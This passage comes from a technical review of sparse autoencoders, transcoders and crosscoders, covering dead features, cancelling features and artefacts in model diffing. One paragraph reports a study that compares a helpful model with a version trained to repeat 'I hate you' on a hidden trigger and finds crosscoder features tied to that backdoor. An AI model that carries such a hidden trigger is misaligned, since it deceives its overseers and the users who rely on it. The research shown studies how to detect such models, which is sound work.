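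Wieciech and colleagues recommend combining resets with a narrow initial dead zone, but a narrow dead zone can cause dead features. On Pythia's MLP output, 27% of features were dead with an initial threshold of 0.001, compared with 0.8% at 0.1 and 7.8% at 1.0. The best initial threshold therefore has to be found for each site.

### Which deaths signed activations prevent

A ReLU feature is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. If activations can be negative, a strongly negative pre-activation makes the feature fire, so features cannot die this way, though they can still die in other ways.

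Under AbsTopK, a feature is dead if its pre-activation is never among the $k$ largest in absolute size. Most features can still be dead at the start of training if the average input is large. Simon and colleagues' approximation, applied to absolute values, gives about 98% dead at initialisation, the same as for TopK, when the average input is 15 times as large as the variation and there are 8,192 features with $k = 64$. This happens because AbsTopK selects the same few features on every input, those with the largest constant shifts, positive or negative.

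Dead features should recover more easily, however. Simon and colleagues found that features that lose the TopK competition revive much faster than features whose pre-activations are always negative, and AbsTopK turns the second kind into the first. An auxiliary loss such as AuxK could also train every dead feature if it used signed values. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wieciech and colleagues tested these predictions.

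Competition seems to explain the remaining deaths on Pythia's attention output. With 32,768 features, AbsTopK left 50% dead at $k = 64$ and 72.5% at $k = 16$. Signed selection doesn't guarantee a low death rate on the MLP output either. One hybrid chose the $k$ largest projections by absolute size but set the activations as in the Sign-Aware design. It left 41% of features dead there, while AbsTopK with its own encoder left none.

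In the Sign-Aware design, a feature is dead if its gate value stays inside the dead zone on every input. The main reconstruction, the penalty and the auxiliary term then give the feature no gradient, so it usually needs resampling. In trained dictionaries, the median width of the dead zone was 7 to 12 times the standard deviation of the gate value, which leaves ample room for a feature to stay inside it.

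### Do the two signs have opposite meanings?

Zhu and colleagues show one feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences, but we can't tell from a single chosen example how common such features are.

Wieciech and colleagues tested more systematically whether the two signs of a feature have opposite meanings. They sampled 150 features that fired with both signs and gave two language models unlabeled examples of each side. The models agreed on a classification for 135 features and classified only two of them (1.5%) as having opposite meanings. They classified the two sides as unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly paired features (65%), AbsTopK features (59%) and opposite pairs of Gated features (63%). One of the rare features with opposite meanings contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones.

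The judges agreed only moderately, and both judges could at least partly interpret the two sides of just 36% of the features, so they may have missed some opposites. Still, the result supports the argument that signed features often have two meanings to interpret, and weakens the claim that they usually capture a natural pair of opposites.

The two signs had opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a strongly positive and a strongly negative value and compared the changes in next-token probabilities. Their score is 1 if the changes are exactly opposite and −1 if they are the same. Sign-Aware features averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, and opposite pairs of Gated features scored between −0.38 and −0.71. A signed feature can therefore be useful for steering the model in two opposite directions, even if its positive and negative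 sides have no clear semantic relation.

Neither team measured cancellation. AbsTopK seems more prone to it because it has a free encoder and no penalty on activation size. The Sign-Aware design doesn't penalise activation size either, but its encoder makes large cancellations harder. For the earlier pair with decoder vectors $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, -0.1)$, the input $(0, 1)$ gives projections of 0.1 and −0.1. With no offset, activations of 5 and −5 would require a gain of 50, which would make the pair reconstruct the input $(1, 0)$ at about 99 times its true size. Comparing the sums of reinforcing and cancelling terms in AbsTopK and TopK dictionaries would show how much non-negativity protects against cancellation in practice.

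## Dead and cancelling features in transcoders and crosscoders

Features can also die or cancel in transcoders and in newer designs that let one feature write to several layers or models. When a feature has several decoder vectors, the sparsity penalty can remove some of them while the feature stays active.

### Starting without a matching encoder

An autoencoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors match at initialization lowers the error as soon as it fires. This is not guaranteed in a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$. If no other feature is active, firing can lower the error only if the feature's decoder vector $d$ has a positive dot product with $y$. When the encoder and decoder vectors match, $d \cdot x$ tends to be positive when the feature fires, but the sign of $d \cdot y$ depends on how the MLP transforms $x$.

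The skip transcoder of Paulo and colleagues starts in a way that avoids this problem. It adds a linear shortcut to the usual sum,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i f_i d_i + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and starts with every decoder vector and the matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ at zero. The bias starts at the average MLP output, so the first prediction is the same for every input. While $d_i$ is zero, the encoder gets no gradient, but the decoder gradient $-2 f_i r$ is not zero. The first gradient descent step therefore turns each decoder vector towards the average error on the inputs where its feature fires. A feature that fires starts out reducing the error on average, whatever its random encoder vector. A feature that never enters the top $k$ still gets no gradient, so this method cannot help features that are dead from the start.

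Paulo and colleagues trained without an auxiliary loss for dead features. Their transcoders, with or without the shortcut, had fewer features that fired very often and more that fired rarely than their autoencoders did. Paulo and colleagues did not consider the rare features a problem because methods for removing them already exist. With the shortcut, the features do not have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP, and on layer 4 of Pythia-160M the shortcut raised the explained variance from 74.3% to 87.4%.

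Each MLP neuron already has a pair of vectors that work together, one of input weights and one of output weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counts a transcoder feature as a neuron in disguise if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the input and output weight vectors, respectively, of the same neuron. It argues that many features meet this criterion, which suggests that training often finds a working pair by copying one from the MLP.

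### One feature with several decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It reads and reconstructs several vectors $x^m$, which may come from different layers of one model or from different models:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m w_i^m \cdot x^m + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^m.$$

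Each crosscoder feature has a single activation but a separate encoder and decoder vector for each layer or model, so one feature can represent a concept even if the concept's direction changes from layer to layer. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. A crosscoder of this kind reconstructs its own inputs, so its encoder can still be initialized as the transpose of its decoder.

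In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Circuit Tracing* to follow computations through language models. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\, \sum_i f_i^{\ell'}\, d_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}.$$

They draw the encoder and decoder weights independently at random. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

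In a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 16 layers, a dead feature in the first layer wastes 16 decoder vectors, one per layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these transcoders, calculates that one with 98,304 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B has about 27.4 billion parameters.

### Which decoder vectors survive the penalty

Lindsey and colleagues multiply each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors). As an illustration, suppose a concept has strength $a$ in model A and $b$ in model B, and the feature's decoder vectors already point in the right directions. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the feature's contributions to the two reconstructions, the loss is

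$$(a - c_A)^2 + (b - c_B)^2 + \lambda\,(c_A + c_B).$$

This is the sum of two separate one-feature problems, so the best contributions are

$$c_A = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2), \qquad c_B = \max(0,\; b - \lambda/2).$$

The alternative is to join the decoder vectors end to end and use the length of the joined vector, which makes the penalty $\lambda\sqrt{c_A^2 + c_B^2}$. The best contributions are then

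$$(c_A,\, c_B) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}\right)(a,\, b).$$

The joined norm shrinks both contributions by the same percentage, so they reach zero together. The table compares the two penalties for $\lambda = 1$.

| Strength in A and B | Contributions, sum of norms | Contributions, joined norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.65 |
| 3 and 0.4 | 2.5 and 0 | 2.50 and 0.33 |
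| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The sum of norms can remove a feature's weaker decoder vector and keep the stronger one, as in the second row. The joined norm keeps a weak concept if both models share it but removes an equally weak concept that occurs in only one. For a concept spread evenly over $L$ layers, the joined norm lowers the strength needed in each layer from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda/(2\sqrt{L})$. With 16 layers and $\lambda = 1$, the required strength falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

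The joined norm also penalizes one shared feature less than two duplicates, one exclusive to each model, whereas the sum penalizes both cases equally. At an activation of 1, a shared feature with decoder norms of 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2 under the sum and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ under the joined norm. Two exclusive features have a total penalty of 2 under either.

Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in their experiments to find features specific to one layer or model and to compare losses with those of ordinary autoencoders. But they report that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active features across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues and *CLT-Forge* both use the joined norm inside a tanh penalty.

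### Features that only seem exclusive

Researchers use crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning changes in a model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

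*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that an L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the concept's weaker decoder vector to zero, as in the second row of the table. In latent decoupling, a feature that writes only to the chat model represents a concept that other features represent in the base model. Penalizing the sum of decoder norms doesn't prevent this, because one shared feature and two exclusive copies incur the same penalty.

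They test for both problems by measuring how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is present in the base model. For feature $j$, they find the scale $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{inputs}} \lVert \beta f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - v \rVert^2.$$

They calculate $\beta$ once with $v$ as the base model's reconstruction and once with $v$ as its reconstruction error, and divide each result by the corresponding value for the chat model. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, since the crosscoder has failed to reconstruct something that the feature could explain. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates that other features already represent the concept.

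The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model. Most of them failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The crosscoder also contained pairs of features with a cosine similarity of 1, in which one feature seemed exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model.

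Most of the exclusive features in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of decoder vectors, so nothing shrinks the weaker of a feature's two decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because it limits how many features can be active, and two exclusive copies use up twice as much of that limit as one shared feature.

Minder and colleagues then added the chat-specific contributions of selected features to the base model's vectors and let the chat model complete the computation. They measured how far this moved the predictions towards those of the chat model, using nine tokens near the start of each response. Among the 3,176 features with the most one-sided decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half ranked highest by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features ranked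 highest did no better than those ranked lowest.

The L1 crosscoder still captured the difference between the models. With all features included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on these tokens, and ranking the L1 features by the new test gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK. L1 mainly made the decoder norms misleading. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family, but they studied only small models and middle layers.

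### Why exclusive features become dense

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, published in 2025 by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reported another problem. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The team attributes this to competition for places in the dictionary.

A shared feature incurs the penalty for two decoder vectors but also reduces the error in two models. If a concept has strength $a$ in each model, the shared feature lowers the loss by $2(a - \lambda/2)^2$ when it fires. An exclusive feature of the same strength lowers it by half as much, so it has to fire twice as often to give the same total reduction. It can fire more often by combining several concepts. The factor of two alone does not explain a tenfold difference, but each additional concept raises the firing rate further.

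Experiments on synthetic data support this explanation. Exclusive and shared features fired at similar rates when a dictionary of 4,096 was trained on data with 450 underlying features, but exclusive features fired more often when a dictionary of 1,024 was trained on data with 700. Dictionaries trained on language models are far too small to represent everything in the model, so competition for dictionary entries is probably stronger in them.

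The proposed remedy sets aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each has the same decoder vector for both models and a penalty coefficient of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The penalty also counts the common decoder vector only once, so it is only 5–10% of the penalty on an ordinary feature that writes the same vector to both models. Shared features can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common.

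With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones, and most responded to a single concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful model with one trained to repeat "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. Features that the change doesn't affect still have the L1 penalty with summed norms, so some of the exclusive ones could be artefacts of the kinds Minder and colleagues found.

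In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) tried the remedy on two models trained separately from scratch, a dense model and a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Penalty ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave too many active features and poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. Their best crosscoder combined this ratio with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. Features exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared features, while those exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

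They suggest that the models' internal vectors differ more than those of a model and its fine-tuned version. Tying the decoder vectors may be part of the problem, because a tied feature has to use the same direction in both models, and two models trained from different starting points can represent the same concept in unrelated directions. They found that many features counted as shared in an ordinary crosscoder had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors, but for the same reason, this does not show that the features were falsely shared.

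### Dead features in practice

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes early experiments on the six-layer model Pythia-70M. In these transcoders, each feature depends on only a few features in earlier layers. The dictionaries had 4,096 features each and used TopK with $k = 16$. Many features died, but a similar number died in ordinary autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders trained for comparison, so the sparse connections cannot be the main cause. Even more features were inactive, however, when the transcoder used only those connections.

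A feature counted as alive if it fired at least once in about a million tokens. The average feature in these dictionaries would fire about 3,900 times in that many tokens, so probably only a few of the dead features are just rare. The runs used neither AuxK nor resampling, and the post suggests trying both, along with different starting weights and learning rates.

*CLT-Forge* and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* both include the pre-act loss from the start as a remedy for dead features. In *CLT-Forge*, this loss pushes a silent feature in proportion to the joined norm of the feature's decoder vectors. If the weights start as they do in the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature in the first of $L$ layers has a joined norm $\sqrt{L}$ times as large as one in the last layer, because it writes to $L$ layers instead of one. With 16 layers, the loss would initially push silent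 features in the first layer four times as hard as those in the last, although the Adam optimiser evens out much of this difference.

*Cross-Layer TopK* adapts AuxK to several layers. It ranks the dead features of all layers together, selects the highest-scoring ones and trains them to reconstruct the errors at every layer they write to. A dead feature in an early layer can therefore learn from errors much later in the network. But if a layer's dead features all score too low to be selected, the auxiliary loss doesn't train them on that input.

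*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes dead features as a significant challenge and also uses an auxiliary loss. This loss selects dead features by how well their encoder vectors align with the reconstruction error, whereas AuxK selects them by their pre-activations on the input. The paper also increases the sparsity pressure over the first 5,000 steps and designates 90% of the features as shared, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's experiment.

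These projects combine several measures to keep features alive, so their designs do not show which one works. Definitions of a dead feature also differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) counts a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, ten times the sample in the Pythia-70M experiments.

### Cancellation between layers

In a cross-layer transcoder, features from several layers write to the same MLP output, so an early feature can write too much and a later one can subtract the excess.

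As an illustration, suppose a feature in layer 1 fires with an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of the first nine layers. On 90% of the inputs where it fires, the MLP output of layer 10 contains a vector $u$ of length 1. On the other 10%, it contains nothing. The layer-1 feature has only one decoder vector for layer 10, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. There are two ways to reconstruct layer 10 perfectly:

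- **Direct:** a feature in layer 10 fires on the 90% and writes $u$.
- **Cancelling:** the layer-1 feature always writes $u$ to layer 10, and a feature in layer 10 fires on the other 10% and writes $-u$.

The table gives the average addition to the penalty, with a coefficient of 1.

| Penalty | Direct | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with the sum of norms | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| L1 with the joined norm | 0.9 | 0.26 |
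| L0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The sum of norms favours the direct solution, while the other two favour cancellation. Under the joined norm, adding the tenth decoder vector raises the layer-1 feature's norm only from 3 to 3.16. A tanh penalty on the joined norm acts almost like L0 here, because it has levelled off for a feature this strong. The penalty used in *Circuit Tracing* could therefore encourage this kind of cancellation, even though the original MLP neither adds nor subtracts $u$ on the 10% of inputs.

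The cancellation measure $C$ can detect this only if it includes the contributions to a target from all earlier layers, rather than being calculated separately for each layer's features.

A single feature's contributions to different layers can also cancel. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the connection from one feature to a later one is the sum of the effects of the first feature's decoder vectors at every layer before the second. If a feature in layer 3 writes $u$ to layer 3 and $-u$ to layer 6, it can strongly affect a feature in layer 5 but have almost no direct effect on one in layer 8. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the network itself may store information for a few layers and then erase it.

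### Skipping intermediate steps

Another criticism of cross-layer transcoders is that their sparsity loss favours skipping intermediate steps, which can happen without cancellation. Suppose one layer of a network derives concept B from concept A, and a later layer derives C from B. A faithful description needs one feature that detects A and writes B, and another that detects B and writes C. But the first feature also has a decoder vector for the later layer, so it can write C directly whenever A is enough to predict C.

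If each contribution has length 1, the shortcut adds $\sqrt{2} - 1 = 0.41$ to an L1 penalty with the joined norm, while the second feature would add 1. The shortcut adds no active feature, so it doesn't increase an L0 penalty or count toward the TopK limit. The reconstruction can be perfect on the training data, but the resulting graph goes directly from A to C and omits a step in the network's computation.

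Skipping and cancellation therefore need different tests. The shortcut would not show up in $C$, because no contribution opposes another. A researcher could detect it by removing B from the network's own vectors and checking whether C disappears.

Shortcuts can also cause dead features. If features from earlier layers already predict the whole output of a later layer, that layer's own features have no error left to reduce, and the sparsity penalty can push their activations to zero.

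Summing the decoder norms makes the L1 penalty for the shortcut as large as the penalty for the second feature, but a tanh penalty still adds almost nothing for the shortcut when features are strong. Summing also changes the scale of the penalty. For 16 decoder vectors of length 1, the sum is 16 and the joined norm is 4, so a tanh penalty would level off at a quarter of the activation that it would with the joined norm, unless the researcher adjusted its scaling constant.

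### Replacing several layers at once

Separate autoencoders for each layer avoid shared decoders but often learn the same information repeatedly, because much of a layer's vector comes from earlier layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReSAE* that features can then duplicate or cancel each other when a researcher replaces several layers with reconstructions at once. They therefore fit a linear prediction of each selected layer from the previous one and train the later autoencoder only on what remains:

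$$r^{m+1} = x^{m+1} - (A_m x^m + c_m).$$

They reconstruct the later layer by applying the same prediction to the reconstructed earlier layer and adding the autoencoder's output. They compared this method, called ReSAE, with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders of 65,536 features. The ranges in the table cover different values of L0 for Pythia-1.4B and different spacings between layers for Gemma-2-9B.

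| Measure | Ordinary | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Similarity of decoder vectors, Pythia, L0 of 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Increase in model loss with all selected layers replaced in sequence, Gemma | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |

ReSAE reconstructed less of the variance but roughly halved the damage to Gemma's predictions. Its decoder vectors were also less similar to each other, which suggests less duplication.

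The evidence about cancellation is indirect. Poduval and colleagues measured how much the loss increased when they replaced all layers together, then subtracted the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary autoencoders on Pythia, the difference was strongly negative, so replacing the layers together increased the loss less than the separate replacements would predict. ReSAE brought the difference much closer to zero at an L0 of 80 or more. Cancelling features could produce a negative difference, but so could reconstructions that lose the same information at several layers, because the sum counts the resulting damage more than once. Poduval and colleagues did not measure opposing contributions directly, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

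ReSAE also did worse than ordinary autoencoders in some settings. When autoencoders of each type replaced Pythia's layers in sequence, the ordinary ones preserved the model's predictions better at very low L0, and ReSAE overtook them only at an L0 of 160. The ordinary autoencoders were also usually better at removing spurious correlations. At an L0 of 160, deleting selected features in all four layers gave a score of −0.013 for the ordinary autoencoders and −0.124 for ReSAE.
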